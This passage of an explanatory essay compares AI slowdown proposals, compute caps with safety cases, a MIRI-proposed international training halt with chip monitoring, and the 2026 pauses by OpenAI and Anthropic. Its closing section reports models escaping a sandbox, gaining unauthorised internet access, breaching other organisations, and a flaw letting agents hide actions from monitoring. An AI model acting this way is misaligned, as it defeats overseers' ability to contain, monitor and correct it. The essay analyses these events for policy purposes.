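felipecalerof's proposal also starts from research compute, but uses money as well as prohibition. Each company could use only a certain amount of compute for research in a year. A progressive tax would apply just below that cap, starting at a level that small developers never reach, and rise as a company approached the cap.

felipecalerof adds a second cap on individual training runs, for a good reason. Final training runs seem to use only about a tenth of research compute. Suppose a company uses 100 units for research, of which 10 go to its largest run. If the regulator cut the total to 50 and did nothing else, the company could put all 50 into one run, five times as large as before.

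A company could raise its cap by getting approval for a *safety case*, a structured argument that it can manage the added risk. This makes the proposal partly targeted and gives companies an incentive to comply that an ordinary common cap lacks. The welfare gain from this incentive depends on whether officials can judge safety cases correctly.

The regulator must also be able to tell which compute is used for research. As a rough check, felipecalerof suggests subtracting the compute that serves customers from the company's total, but a dishonest company could report research compute as serving customers. The cap on single training runs helps because a very large run is hard to disguise.

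A more worrying problem is that the cap would bind only the leaders. Smaller rivals could catch up, and more labs would then compete at the frontier, which makes racing worse in Gan's model. felipecalerof acknowledges this and suggests that a limit on the whole field might also be necessary. A company could also split in two to avoid the cap, so the regulator would have to count related companies together.

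felipecalerof prefers a long slowdown to a short pause. If developers reached dangerous capabilities while catching up after a six-month pause, society would have less time at that stage than without the pause. Caps that rise gradually avoid some of this, though a full pause could still be right if harm jumps suddenly and nobody can tell in advance where.

### An international halt

The strictest proposal comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that studies the dangers of superintelligence. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, proposes that the United States and China lead a coalition that bans all training above $10^{24}$ operations. People could keep using existing models. The ban might last for decades, until researchers knew how to build superintelligence safely.

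| Operations used in training | Consequence |
|---|---|
| More than $10^{22}$ | Needs approval and monitoring under the proposed halt |
| More than $10^{24}$ | Forbidden under the proposed halt |
| More than $10^{25}$ | Triggers extra safety duties in the EU |
| More than $10^{26}$ | Triggers reporting duties in New York |

The size at which a training run comes under New York's law is a hundred times the limit in the proposed halt. The halt is almost purely uniform, since not even the most careful developer would be allowed to exceed its limit.

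To enforce the limit, the coalition would have to know where the chips are and how they are used. Anyone with more than the equivalent of 16 H100s, an AI chip that Nvidia makes, would have to keep them in a monitored facility. Sixteen of these chips cost about $500,000 in 2025 and would take roughly two to five years to reach the limit of $10^{24}$ operations, so someone with fewer chips would struggle to exceed it alone. Al Ramiah and colleagues also suggest building limits into the chips so that a large cluster would shut down if it exceeded its allowance.

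Better algorithms are a serious problem for any fixed compute limit because they let developers build stronger models with the same compute. Al Ramiah and colleagues would lower the limit whenever a model matched earlier performance with less compute. Bommasani and colleagues advise lawmakers to be ready to replace the metric as well as the threshold. Scher and colleagues would restrict research into better algorithms. That would solve the problem in principle, but checking what researchers are working on is much harder and more intrusive than counting chips.

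felipecalerof points out that pressure to break such a limit grows with time. As the hidden potential for progress builds up, more countries and companies can afford to pass the limit, and each would gain more by doing so.

Scher and colleagues acknowledge that their proposed halt would give up useful new AI and the US lead, impose losses on industry and financial markets, and create some risk of authoritarian abuse. They accept these drawbacks because they think even a 10 per cent chance of human extinction is intolerable. In the two-developer example, the case for a full halt also depended on how much harm the careless developer did. So most of the disagreement over this proposal is about the size of the danger, which a better-designed treaty would not settle.

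### The pauses of 2026

Companies also stopped some of their own work in 2026. Heath (2026) reported in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* that OpenAI had paused frontier training and moved resources to safety after an unreleased model escaped its *sandbox*, the closed environment meant to contain it. The pause lasted two weeks and covered only reinforcement learning, or training by trial and error, for models that OpenAI meant to release. In *Path to Astra* (September 2026), OpenAI said that it had also kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August.

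Anthropic's pause was narrower still. The company said in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (August 2026) that it had halted outside cybersecurity evaluations and paused its riskier reinforcement learning environments for several weeks. A month earlier, it had disclosed that its models had breached other organisations.

OpenAI stopped again on 20 September, after a research model used a configuration error to gain limited internet access. The Press Trust of India reported that this pause covered training, evaluating and running its most capable models with tools. The company resumed training and internal use on 1 October, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. Security testing was in effect exempt, because OpenAI had teams of AI agents try to break out of its systems before it resumed. The agents found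 previously unknown flaws in widely used software and ways to reach the internet, which the company says it fixed.

The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that METR and another research group, Redwood Research, had found further weaknesses in an earlier review, including one that could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI said it had patched the weaknesses that affected its production safeguards, but the two groups had not verified this.

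These pauses show that a large developer can stop some of its most advanced work at short notice and use the time to find security flaws. They can't show how a government pause on all developers would affect welfare. Each company chose when to stop and what to exempt, presumably because it thought stopping was better than continuing. A binding pause would also stop companies that saw no reason to stop, including careful ones with much to lose as well as careless ones.

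The companies' rivals were also free to keep going, so even the effect on OpenAI would have been different under a common rule. Customers apparently kept their access to existing models, and we can learn little from a delay of a few weeks about what they would lose if better models came years later.

Even if OpenAI had put all its compute into safety research for those 11 days, and that research were as productive as Gan assumes, later hazard would have fallen by only about 8 per cent. Nobody could detect a change of that size in a few months of incident reports, especially while the company was also rewriting its security rules and looking harder for incidents.
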